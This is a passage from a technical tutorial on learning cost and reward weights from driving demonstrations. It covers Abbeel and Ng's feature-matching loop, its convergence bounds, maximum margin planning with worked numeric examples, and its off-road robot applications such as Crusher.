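The last weights used to generate a policy, $(0.37, -0.93)$, do not make the expert optimal. An average of B and C can be optimal only if B and C tie for first place, which requires $w_1 + 0.4\,w_2 = 0.6\,w_1$, or $w_2 = -w_1$. They beat A only if $w_1$ is positive. Apart from the zero reward, the expert is therefore optimal only under weights proportional to $(1, -1)$. Relative to the right lane, the last weights penalise an unsafe gap 2.5 times as heavily as those do. Under the last weights, the expert scores only 0.17, less than C, and a planner using them would always drive like C.

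Running step 2 once more doesn't reliably fix this. The largest margin is now zero, and both $(0, 0)$ and positive multiples of $(1, -1)$ achieve it. If a small measurement error moves the expert just inside the triangle formed by the three policies, $(0, 0)$ is the only solution.

The mixture would also feel odd to ride in. The car never follows too closely on three journeys out of four, but does so 40 per cent of the time on the fourth, whereas the expert may have done so for about 10 per cent of every journey. A linear reward gives both patterns the same value, though a passenger on the fourth journey might not.

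The engineer can replace the mixture with a single policy that has the same feature expectations, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove. Let $x_j(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $j$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The single policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\,x_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_j \lambda_j\,x_j(s,a')}.$$

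Suppose C encounters a traffic situation twice per journey and always drops back, while B encounters it six times and always stays close. If the mixture uses C for 75% of journeys and B for 25%, each accounts for an average of 1.5 encounters per journey, so the single policy drops back half the time in that situation. The single policy spreads the unsafe gaps over all the journeys. But it draws a new action at every step, so the car may waver between the two styles during a journey, whereas the mixture would keep to one.

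### The projection version

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic programming solver. Instead of using the whole list to set the weights, it keeps one running average $\bar\mu$, and moves it towards each new policy $\mu_i$ until it is as close to the expert as that line allows:

$$\bar\mu \;\leftarrow\; \bar\mu + \alpha\,(\mu_i - \bar\mu), \qquad \alpha = \frac{(\mu_i-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{(\mu_i-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_i-\bar\mu)}.$$

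The next weights are simply $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, and the distance $t$ is their length. On the three-policy example this version agrees with the max-margin version until C arrives, and then it slows down:

| Policy just added | Distance to expert | Weight on unsafe gap, per unit of weight on right lane | Best policy under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0.707 | +0.14 | B |
| B | 0.167 | −2.50 | C |
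| C | 0.084 | −0.15 | B |
| B | 0.060 | −1.33 | C |
| C | 0.052 | −0.43 | B |
| B | 0.046 | −1.24 | C |

The expert's ratio is −1, and the fitted ratio swings above and below it because each new policy overshoots in whichever feature the last weights favoured. Stopping one round earlier or later would give a quite different tradeoff between lane and gap but hardly change the distance to the expert.

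### How many rounds

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The argument is mostly one right-angled triangle. Let $d$ be the current distance to the expert. The new policy is the best one in the direction of $w$, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does. In the worst case it is exactly level with the expert and some distance $D$ to the side. The current average, the expert and the new policy then form a triangle with a right angle at the expert, and the nearest point on the long side is $dD/\sqrt{d^2+D^2}$ away. One round therefore multiplies the distance by at most $D/\sqrt{D^2+d^2}$.

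With $k$ features between 0 and 1, $D$ can't exceed $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, and $d$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ until the loop stops. Each round must then shrink the distance by at least the factor

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}}.$$

The distance starts at no more than $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound is the number of such factors needed to reduce it to $\varepsilon$. The argument assumes that some policy could produce the measured $\mu_E$. Sampling noise can make that false, and for that case the paper's longer proof shows convergence to a small ball around the measured $\mu_E$.

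For 15 features, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 10$ (the loose standard from the sample-size calculation), the guaranteed reduction in distance is about 0.03 per cent a round, which gives a bound of about 11,000 rounds. This bound is a worst case, and the example above cut the distance by three quarters in its first round. If the method did need 11,000 rounds, it would be useless for most driving tasks, because each round solves a whole planning problem.

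*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the projection version is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which explains why it slows down. That method, which dates from 1956, minimises a smooth function over a region by solving a series of linear problems. Known results about it remove the logarithm from the bound and suggest a fix for the slowdown. In the example, the running average still gives A a share of about 11 per cent after the last round in the table, although the exact match doesn't use A. An "away step" takes weight directly off a policy like A instead of letting its share fade gradually.

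With away steps, Zahavy and colleagues prove, the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and no longer with $1/\varepsilon^2$. The squared distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\rho n}$ after $n$ rounds, where

$$\rho = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2\,C^2}{8k}$$

and $C$ measures how far each face of the region of possible feature expectations is from the corners not on it. This can still be slow. With 15 features and $(1-\gamma)C = 0.1$, the guarantee allows 12,000 rounds for the squared distance to fall by a factor of 2.7. In practice away steps did help. On a 5-by-5 grid and a simulated three-lane highway, with ten runs of each method, the away-step version had a clear advantage.

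According to *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), the max-margin version corresponds to a stronger member of the same family. It recomputes the shares of all the policies at every round, which is why it drops A at once in the example. The paper concludes that the max-margin version should converge faster than the projection version, and says the 2004 experiments observed this. But in those experiments, on a 128-by-128 grid and averaged over 40 runs, Abbeel and Ng reported that the two converged at similar rates and the projection version did slightly better. The max-margin version makes the best use of the policies it has, but the weights also determine the next policy, and the best weights for one round needn't lead to the most useful new policy.

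### Five styles on a simulated highway

The highway experiment tested whether the loop could learn a driving style from a short recording. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres a second, faster than all the other cars, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features record which of the three lanes the car is in, or whether it is off the road to the left or right. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in its lane, rounded to a whole number of car lengths from −7 to +2, where 0 means a collision.

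One of the authors drove each style for two minutes, or 1,200 steps:

- "Nice" avoids collisions above all, then prefers the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road.
- "Nasty" hits as many cars as possible.
- "Right lane nice" stays in the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars there.
- "Right lane nasty" drives off the road on the right and comes back to hit cars in the right lane.
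- "Middle lane" stays in the middle and ignores all other cars, driving into any that are in the way.

For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the loop for 30 iterations and then picked a policy by inspection. They printed six of the 15 features, with the weights that generated the chosen policy:

| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
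| Nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learned | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | Expert | 0.1167 | 0.0000 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned | 0.1332 | 0.0000 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
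| Right lane nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 |
| | Learned | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7447 | 0.2554 |
| | Weight | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
| | Learned | 0.0569 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2666 | 0.7334 |
| | Weight | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
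| Middle lane | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The expert's figures are shares of time. The nice driver, for example, spent 718 of the 1,200 steps in the right lane. The shares for the two right-lane styles exactly mirror each other. This is surprising for two separate drives, and the paper doesn't explain it.

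The numbers are mostly consistent with the judgement that Abbeel and Ng made by eye. For four of the five styles, the lane shares are within about four percentage points of the expert's. The exception is Nasty, where the policy hits cars at about the right rate but spends 32 per cent of the time in the middle lane, compared with the expert's 47 per cent. That shortfall would not matter to someone who only wanted to see cars being hit, but someone who cared about the middle lane would rate the policy a third lower than the expert.

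The nice policy is in collision for 0.0001 of the time, and the expert never is. The difference is tiny in feature distance, but at ten steps a second it amounts to one step of collision for roughly every 17 minutes of driving. Under the guarantee, an error of 0.0001 in collisions counts the same as an equal error in lane choice.

Picking a policy by inspection also adds human judgement that isn't part of the algorithm. The experiment shows that 30 iterations produced at least one policy that looked right for each style, but not that the last policy or the mixture would have looked right.

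### Reading the weights literally

Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, but that the values "generally make intuitive sense". The signs do make sense, since the nice weights penalise collisions and the nasty weights reward them. The nice weights even put the five positions in the order that style prescribes, although the middle lane's weight is only 0.0001 higher than the left lane's.

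The sizes of the weights are harder to accept, because the nice driver had put avoiding collisions above everything else. For this driver, a step in the middle lane instead of the right loses $0.0318 - 0.0078 = 0.0240$. A step in collision loses 0.0767, about as much as 3.2 steps, or a third of a second, in the middle lane. Leaving the road on the right instead of staying in the right lane loses 0.0353 a step, so avoiding a one-second collision justifies at most 2.2 seconds off the road. If the detour took three seconds, a planner using these weights would score higher by hitting the other car.

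However, the table omits nine of the 15 weights, those for every nonzero distance to the nearest car. A car that hits another usually gets close to it first, so those weights could add a lot to the penalty for a collision. The right-lane-nasty row suggests that they matter. Its printed weights reward collisions and make the right lane slightly better than the verge (0.0590 against 0.0564), so with those weights alone the car should never leave the lane, but the learned policy spends 73 per cent of its time off the road. Presumably, some of the missing weights discourage being in the lane near a car without hitting it.

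The missing weights may make up most of the nice driver's weight vector. The max-margin version returns weights of length 1 as long as some margin remains. If it produced this row, the six printed weights account for less than 1 per cent of the squared length and the nine distance weights for the rest. The projection version returns shorter weights as it nears the expert's feature expectations, so the small printed weights could also mean that the loop was close to finishing. The paper doesn't say which version produced the highway results.

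Even a complete list would partly reflect the loop's history. In each of the five rows, the weights on the five positions add up to zero, apart from rounding, because the geometry makes them proportional to the difference between two sets of shares that each add up to 1.

In the middle-lane row, for example, the expert never drove in the left or right lane, and the style specified no preference about either. Yet the right lane's weight is −0.51 and the left lane's is −0.28. The difference arises because the policies that the loop had found by then spent more time in the right lane than in the left, so it is not evidence that the driver disliked the right lane.

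### On a real car, and without a reward

Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, applied apprenticeship learning to a robotic car. Their algorithm inferred good tradeoffs between the different costs in the car's motion planner from a few demonstrated trajectories, and they tested it on parking lot navigation. This is closer to an engineer's task than the highway simulator is, since the weights go into the cost function of a planner that drives a physical vehicle. However, a slow car in a parking lot can usually stop if its planner makes a poor tradeoff, so success there is little evidence of how heavily the cost function should weight a collision at motorway speed.

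*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer et al., 2024) returns to feature matching without trying to learn a reward, using neural networks that learn the features as well as the policy. The method uses the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations directly as the weights. The paper calls this difference a "witness" because it defines the reward that best separates the expert from the learner. The method re-estimates the difference after each small policy change, so training takes one run of reinforcement learning instead of one per round.

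On ten simulated control tasks, with a single demonstration each and no record of the expert's actions, the method of Jain and colleagues scored 16 per cent higher on average than the competing methods. This result is a reason for someone who only needs a policy to leave the weights out altogether, although the tasks didn't include driving. As the learner approaches the expert, the difference between their feature expectations shrinks, and if they ever match exactly, the final reward is zero in every state.

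## Fitting the weights by maximum margin planning

Feature matching compares averages over all of a driver's driving, whereas maximum margin planning (MMP) compares what the driver did in each scene with everything else the driver could have done there. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, designed it for outdoor robots whose planners search a map for the lowest-cost path to a goal. Each demonstration has its own map, start and goal, and a single set of weights has to explain all of them. Because the weights apply to features, what the method learns on one map can be used on another. If vegetation has a high cost on the training maps, it also has a high cost on a map that the robot has never seen.

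A traffic scene can serve as a map, because delay and closeness to other cars mean the same thing in every scene. In this section, $w$ stands for cost weights, so the planner avoids features with large weights.

### A margin that grows with the task loss

Let $d_i$ be the demonstration in scene $i$, $p$ any other plan for that scene, and $f(p)$ the totals of the features along the plan. The designer also supplies a task loss $L_i(p)$, a number that is zero for the demonstration and grows as a plan becomes a worse substitute for it. MMP asks for weights under which

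$$w\cdot f(p) \;\ge\; w\cdot f(d_i) + L_i(p) \quad\text{for every plan } p \text{ in every scene } i.$$

A plan that runs a few centimetres to the left of the demonstration has almost no task loss, so it may cost almost the same as the demonstration, whereas a plan that ends in a ditch has a large task loss and must cost much more. If the margin were the same for every alternative, the fit would require as large a cost gap between the demonstration and its near-copies as between the demonstration and the plan that ends in the ditch.

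For path planning, the simplest task loss counts the map cells that a plan visits and the demonstrator did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count, so that cells next to the demonstrated path add only a small loss. The designer can also use the task loss to mark certain actions as especially poor, which forces the demonstration to beat them by a wide margin. Or she can constrain the weights directly, for instance by requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

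Two more ingredients turn the requirement into a problem that a computer can solve. The first is a preference for small weights, since here too scaling the weights up would otherwise produce any margin. The second is a slack variable $\zeta_i$ for each scene, which lets the demonstration miss its margins at a price. People don't drive perfectly, and there may be no weights that satisfy every requirement. The full program is

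$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\zeta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot f(d_i) \le w\cdot f(p) - L_i(p) + \zeta_i \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and } p,$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\lambda$ sets how much small weights matter compared with small violations.

### Planning with the loss subtracted

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the map, so there are too many of these constraints to list. For the current weights, only one constraint per scene matters. If the demonstration satisfies the constraint for the plan with the lowest value of $w\cdot f(p) - L_i(p)$, it satisfies all the others too. Finding that plan is called loss-augmented planning. The ordinary planner can do it on an altered cost map, provided that the task loss adds up step by step along the plan, as the cost does.

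Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell compare the subtraction to a handicap in *Learning to Search*. It lowers the cost of bad plans during training, so weights that still give the demonstration the lowest cost will do so by a margin once the subtraction is removed.

At the best weights, each slack variable is exactly as large as its scene's violation, so the program reduces to minimising one function:

$$R(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,w\cdot f(d_i) - \min_{p}\big(w\cdot f(p) - L_i(p)\big)\Big].$$

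The bracket is called the hinge loss. It is zero when the demonstration meets all its margins and grows linearly as it misses them. It is also never smaller than the task loss of $\hat p$, the plan that the finished planner would choose. The minimum in the bracket is at most $w\cdot f(\hat p) - L_i(\hat p)$, so the bracket is at least $w\cdot f(d_i) - w\cdot f(\hat p) + L_i(\hat p)$. Since $\hat p$ minimizes $w\cdot f$, the first two terms together can't be negative, which leaves at least $L_i(\hat p)$. Reducing the hinge loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the planner's mistakes, as measured by the designer's task loss.

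The function $R$ is convex, so it has no false minima, but it has kinks where the lowest-cost plan changes. At a kink there is no unique gradient. A subgradient, the slope of any straight line or plane that touches the function there and stays below it everywhere else, does the same job. Writing $p_i^*$ for the loss-augmented plan in scene $i$, a subgradient is

$$g = \lambda w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(d_i) - f(p_i^*)\big],$$

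the features of the demonstration minus the features of the loss-augmented plan, plus the pull towards small weights. Each round runs the planner on every scene, computes $g$ and replaces $w$ with $w - \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the loss-augmented plan comes closer to other cars than the driver did, closeness becomes more expensive.

Ratliff and colleagues also wrote the problem as a quadratic program of manageable size by adding the value of every state as an unknown. The number of constraints then grows only in proportion to the number of state–action pairs. But a 100-by-100 map with eight moves from each cell has 80,000 such pairs, and every demonstration adds its own set. The subgradient method needs only a fast planner, such as the graph-search algorithm A*, and memory for one plan at a time.

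### One scene behind a truck

A driver comes up behind a slow truck. Each of her options has two features, delay and closeness to other vehicles, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Delay | Closeness | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: overtake wide (the demonstration) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A: stay behind the truck | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B: cut in | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The designer regards staying behind as a mild mistake and cutting in as a serious one. This example starts both weights at zero, uses a step size of 1, and omits the penalty on large weights. Each round adds the features of the loss-augmented plan to the weights and subtracts the features of H. The change is $(+0.5, -0.1)$ if that plan is A and $(-0.2, +0.4)$ if it is B. Any weight that falls below zero is reset to 0, because a negative weight on delay would favor slower plans.

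| Update | Weights before (delay, closeness) | Cost of H | Cost of A − 0.2 | Cost of B − 0.5 | Lowest | Violation | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.50 | B | 0.50 | (0, 0.4), delay reset from −0.2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.4) | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.26 | B | 0.34 | (0, 0.8), delay reset from −0.2 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8) | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.02 | A | 0.28 | (0.5, 0.7) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.03 | B | 0.32 | (0.3, 1.1) |
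| 5 | (0.3, 1.1) | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.19 | A | 0.16 | (0.8, 1.0) |
| 6 | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.18 | B | 0.26 | (0.6, 1.4) |
| 7 | (0.6, 1.4) | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 | B | 0.06 | (0.4, 1.8) |
| 8 | (0.4, 1.8) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 | A | 0.18 | (0.9, 1.7) |
| Check | (0.9, 1.7) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 | H, level with B | 0 | no change |

With the final weights, the plain costs are 0.61 for H, 0.89 for A and 1.11 for B. The cost of staying behind (A) is 0.28 higher than that of the demonstration (H), more than the required 0.2, and the cost of cutting in (B) is higher by exactly the required 0.5.

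The violation goes up as well as down during fitting. This is normal for the subgradient method, which fixes its step sizes in advance and doesn't check whether each step helps.

After the third update, H already has the lowest cost of the three plans, at 0.29 against 0.47 for both of the others. The remaining five updates only widen the gaps. Running the same loop without subtracting the task loss shows why wider gaps are useful. If this loop picks B when all three plans tie at zero, it stops after two updates at weights of $(0.5, 0.3)$, where H has a cost of 0.21 and B has a cost of 0.23. In a new scene where cutting in had a closeness of 0.5 instead of 0.6, a planner with these weights would cut in, even though this is two and a half times as close as the driver chose to be. With weights of $(0.9, 1.7)$, it would still overtake wide, at a cost of 0.61 against 0.94 for cutting in.

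The loop stops at the first weights that meet the margins, which are not the smallest that do. The smallest are about $(0.72, 1.61)$, and the full program returns them for any $\lambda$ up to about 0.12. With a larger $\lambda$, the program starts to accept a worse fit to the demonstration in exchange for smaller weights. At $\lambda = 1$, the best non-negative weights are $(0, 0.4)$, and the planner stays behind the truck for good, because A has a cost of 0.04 and H has a cost of 0.08. So the engineer has to tune $\lambda$, usually by trying several values and comparing the plans on held-out demonstrations.

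The weights also depend on the task loss. If the designer had thought cutting in no worse than staying behind and given both a task loss of 0.2, the smallest weights would be about $(0.56, 0.78)$. Closeness would then count 1.4 times as much as delay, instead of 2.2 times. This difference comes entirely from the designer's opinion of cutting in, since the driver did the same thing in both cases. Even with the original task loss, many other weights also meet the margins.

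### Guarantees, in the order the scenes arrive

With a fixed step size, the weights quickly get close to the minimum of $R$ and then hover around it. With steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, they reach the minimum, but more slowly.

Ratliff and colleagues also analyse a learner that meets the scenes one at a time. In each scene it makes a plan with its current weights, then sees what the expert does and takes one subgradient step. Suppose that the features in each state have length at most 1, and that some fixed weights $w^*$ would have met every margin in every scene. If $\hat p_i$ is the plan that the learner made in scene $i$, its total task loss over $n$ scenes satisfies

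$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\hat p_i) \;\le\; \frac{1+\ln n}{\lambda} + n\lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2.$$

Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{1+\ln n}\,/\,(\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt{n})$ makes the two terms equal, and the right-hand side becomes $2\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$. (The paper omits the factor of 2.) The total grows more slowly than $n$, so the average loss per scene goes to zero. This is called a regret bound because it compares the learner with the weights it would have chosen in hindsight.

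For scenes like the one with the truck, the smallest suitable $w^*$ has length 1.77. After 100 scenes the bound is about 0.84 per scene, which is useless because a planner that cut in every time would have lost only 0.5 per scene. After 10,000 scenes the bound is about 0.11 per scene, which is less than the loss for staying behind once, so a planner that always cut in or always stayed behind would exceed it. The size of the map doesn't appear in the formula, but it would if the margin did not grow with the task loss.

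No weights will satisfy every margin for a real driver. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, drop that assumption and add the total hinge loss of the best fixed weights to the right-hand side. The average then settles at or below that hinge loss instead of going to zero, and because the hinge loss is only a ceiling on the task loss, this can be a weak promise when the driver is erratic. They also bound the expected loss on a new scene. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no more than the average hinge loss recorded during one pass through $T$ training scenes, plus

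$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

For 1,000 scenes and 95 per cent confidence, the extra term is 0.077. The result applies to the average of the weights over the whole pass. It also assumes the scenes are independent, so it does not cover a thousand overlapping clips from one commute.

All of this assumes that the planner finds the minimum-cost plan, which car planners often don't. The 2007 paper shows that moderately inaccurate subgradients raise the long-run upper bound by a moderate factor. It also states that the proof doesn't quite cover the kind of inaccuracy an approximate planner produces.

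### Following the road and hiding in the trees

The experiments in *Maximum Margin Planning* used A* to plan on a grid, with moves from each cell to its eight neighbours. They squared each scene's hinge loss so that badly fitted demonstrations had more influence on the weights, and they scaled each demonstration's contribution to account for its length.

The first experiment fitted the weights twice on the same map, changing only the single example path. The features came from one satellite image, sorted into five colour classes, with blurred copies to indicate what was nearby. When the example path kept to the road, the planner followed roads in a separate region of the image that was not used for training. When the path went through the trees instead, the planner did the same in the new region. The evidence is a pair of pictures with no score, but it shows that the behaviour came from the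 demonstration and was not already built into the features.

The second experiment used laser readings from a helicopter sweep, with features for elevation, reflectance, colour and the local shape of the ground. On held-out parts of the map, the learned path often matched the one the teacher had drawn. Where it didn't, it still avoided buildings and grass and kept to roads.

Ratliff and colleagues then tried two other ways to get the same behaviour, one of which was behavioural cloning. A classifier used the features of the current cell, together with the distance and direction to the goal, to predict which neighbouring cell the teacher would enter next. It was typically right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, yet the paths it produced were poor. A path requires many such predictions in a row. If each were right 85 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the chance of getting 50 in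 a row right would be about 1 in 3,000, and a wrong move takes the robot to a cell where it may have no good example to follow. A planner avoids this problem because it always produces a connected path that ends at the goal.

For the other alternative, a trainer labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the labels. The trainer knew how the planner worked, could watch the results and try again, and had already seen the cost maps that MMP produced. Despite these advantages, the paths planned on the hand-labelled maps were significantly worse on held-out examples, even though the maps looked about right. A map can rank the terrain in the right order and still get the ratios between costs wrong, and those ratios determine how long a detour is worth taking.

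The classifier comparison is less decisive. Ratliff and colleagues say they found it hard to engineer good features for the classifier, and a modern network that took the whole map as input would do better than a regularised linear classifier that takes one cell. The labelling result seems more durable because it concerns what people can judge by eye, which better hardware doesn't change.

### Costs that are not weighted sums

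Poor features limit how good a weighted-sum cost map can be. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues gave MMP a greyscale aerial photograph, five blurred versions of it and a constant. Roads were visible in the photograph, but no weighted sum of these features distinguishes them from their surroundings. The best cost map MMP could find was nearly uniform, so the planner drove almost straight to the goal.

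Their extension, MMPBoost, builds the missing features as it goes:

1. Fit the weights with the current features.
2. Run the loss-augmented planner on every example.
3. Label each cell on the planned path $+1$ (too cheap) and each cell on the demonstrated path $-1$ (too expensive).
4. Train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the original features.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, add its output as a new feature, and go back to step 1.

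On the same photograph, with small regression trees as classifiers, the first new feature turned out to be largely a road detector. Nobody had told the system about roads. MMPBoost also did better than plain MMP with extra features that people had engineered for the imagery. (An implementer should take the direction of the update from *Learning to Search*. The MMPBoost paper prints the difference in the subgradient the wrong way round for costs, which would make the bad plans cheaper.)

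In a second test, closer to driving, an experienced operator steered a large robot by remote control over several kilometres of rough ground. The researchers cut the log into 301 examples, each pairing a sensor map of the 10 metres around the robot with the path the robot then took out of that area. Within a few rounds, MMPBoost had a lower average loss than the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. In one case the engineered costs sent the robot off a narrow track into dense woods, while the learned costs kept it on the track as the operator had. However, the researchers seem to have scored the learned system on the same 301 examples they trained it on, and the engineers had not tuned their system to those examples.

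MMPBoost largely failed Levine and colleagues' highway test, and they consider step 3 a weakness. The classifier is trained only on cells from two paths, the demonstrated one and the current best one, whereas their own method uses the whole state space when it builds a feature.

*Learning to Search* describes MMP's successor, LEARCH, which makes the cost an exponential, $c = e^{s(f)}$, instead of a weighted sum. Each round fits a regression to the same $+1$ and $-1$ labels and adds a small multiple of the fitted function to $s$. Costs are then always positive, which A* requires, and they can cover a very wide range. If $s$ is a weighted sum and vegetation has a weight of 7, going from bare ground to full vegetation multiplies the cost by about 1,100, whereas a linear cost could only add a fixed amount. On one aerial image, this log-linear version reproduced the expert's behaviour in an unseen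 region after six rounds, while linear MMP again took the shortest route. It also reached a much better value of the training objective within 20 rounds than linear MMP did in 300.

LEARCH also removes the dependence on units that affects other max-margin fits. When the regression is linear and uses least squares, the update is $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,C^{-1}g$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $C$ is the sum of the products of the features along both paths. If a single feature is measured in a unit five times smaller, its values become five times larger. Then $g$ grows by a factor of 5 and $C$ by a factor of 25, so the step in the weight shrinks by a factor of 5 and weight times feature is unchanged. This works because LEARCH has no penalty on the length of $w$ and instead limits complexity by stopping early.

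### Demonstrations that no cost can explain

Suppose a driver always leaves twice as much room around parked cars as the features can explain. Over identical tarmac, a shorter path has a lower total cost for any positive cost of tarmac. Because the demonstrated path is longer, each round of fitting lowers the cost of tarmac a little more, and the fitting never finishes. This also lowers the cost of tarmac in every other scene. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, call such examples unachievable and say that people often produce them by taking slightly longer routes than necessary.

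Their remedy is to give the cells on the two paths equal total influence, however long each path is. If the paths differ only in length, the two influences cancel and the cost does not change. In their tests, this balancing made little difference when a planner generated the training paths from a known cost function, which made the paths achievable by construction. It produced significantly better results on held-out examples when people drew the paths.

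Small wobbles need a different treatment, because a person who draws or drives a path may clip the edge of a bush without meaning anything by it. Silver and colleagues let the algorithm replace each demonstration with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it. In one example where two drawn paths ran slightly too close to trees, this tripled the learned cost of trees. Narrow corridors lowered the loss on held-out paths, but wide ones smoothed away useful information. The replacement makes the objective non-convex, although they found that this did no harm in practice when there were several demonstrations.

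Driving demonstrations add another difficulty because the driver discovers the surroundings along the way. MMP needs examples of what the driver intended, but a log only records what she did. If she heads into a cul-de-sac, sees the wall and turns back, the log makes the detour look planned from the start. Silver and colleagues fit a flexible cost function to each drive separately, find the moments whose violations are far larger than the rest, and remove them before fitting the final cost function. The same problem arises in traffic when a driver starts to pull out and then notices a motorcycle.

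(Their paper also contains a slip that would ruin an implementation. It defines the simple task loss as 1 on the demonstrated path and 0 elsewhere, which is the wrong way round.)

### Hundreds of kilometres off-road

The largest test of these methods was on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle that can climb over boulders and cross ditches. It planned long routes from a cost map made in advance from satellite and aerial data, and corrected those routes using its own lasers and cameras. Engineers had been making the cost maps by hand, which took several days per site. With LEARCH, someone instead drew example routes on the imagery and could reuse them whenever the features changed.

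One site of about 60 square kilometres had both an engineered and a learned overhead cost map. To test them, a team member not directly involved in making the maps drew new routes. The score was an average over the planned path, near 0 where the path lay on the drawn route and near 1 where it was far away. The engineered map scored 0.675 and the learned map 0.551, which is 18 per cent lower. Silver and colleagues give the reduction as 23 per cent, perhaps because the engineered score is about 23 per cent higher than the learned one. The learned map's score is still well above 0, so its planned paths often differed from the person's routes.

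The vehicle also drove two courses, at different sites and several months apart, with only the advance map changing between runs. Crusher's onboard perception system scored the terrain that it actually crossed:

| Course | Advance map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
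| 2 | Learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2 to 3 per cent further than with the engineered ones, went 4 to 9 per cent faster and incurred 15 to 23 per cent less cost. As the last column shows, the worst spot on the engineered routes had five to eleven times the cost of the worst spot on the learned ones. On the second course, the worst spot Crusher reached with the engineered map had a higher cost than the worst it reached with no map.

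Each row appears to be a single run, so luck could account for part of a difference. The scoring benefits from the onboard system's data, which was much finer than the maps' data. But engineers built that system over several years, and its costs reflect their view of risk, so a lower total doesn't directly measure damage avoided. Learned maps became the default in 2007 and 2008 and guided more than 600 kilometres of driving monitored by the project's sponsor. This is good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, but little evidence that it would work in traffic, because Crusher averaged about 9 kilometres an hour and the maps described terrain that doesn't react to the vehicle. To use MMP on a road, an engineer has to replace the grid with trajectories that a car can follow among other moving cars.

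### Reproducing behaviour without a true reward

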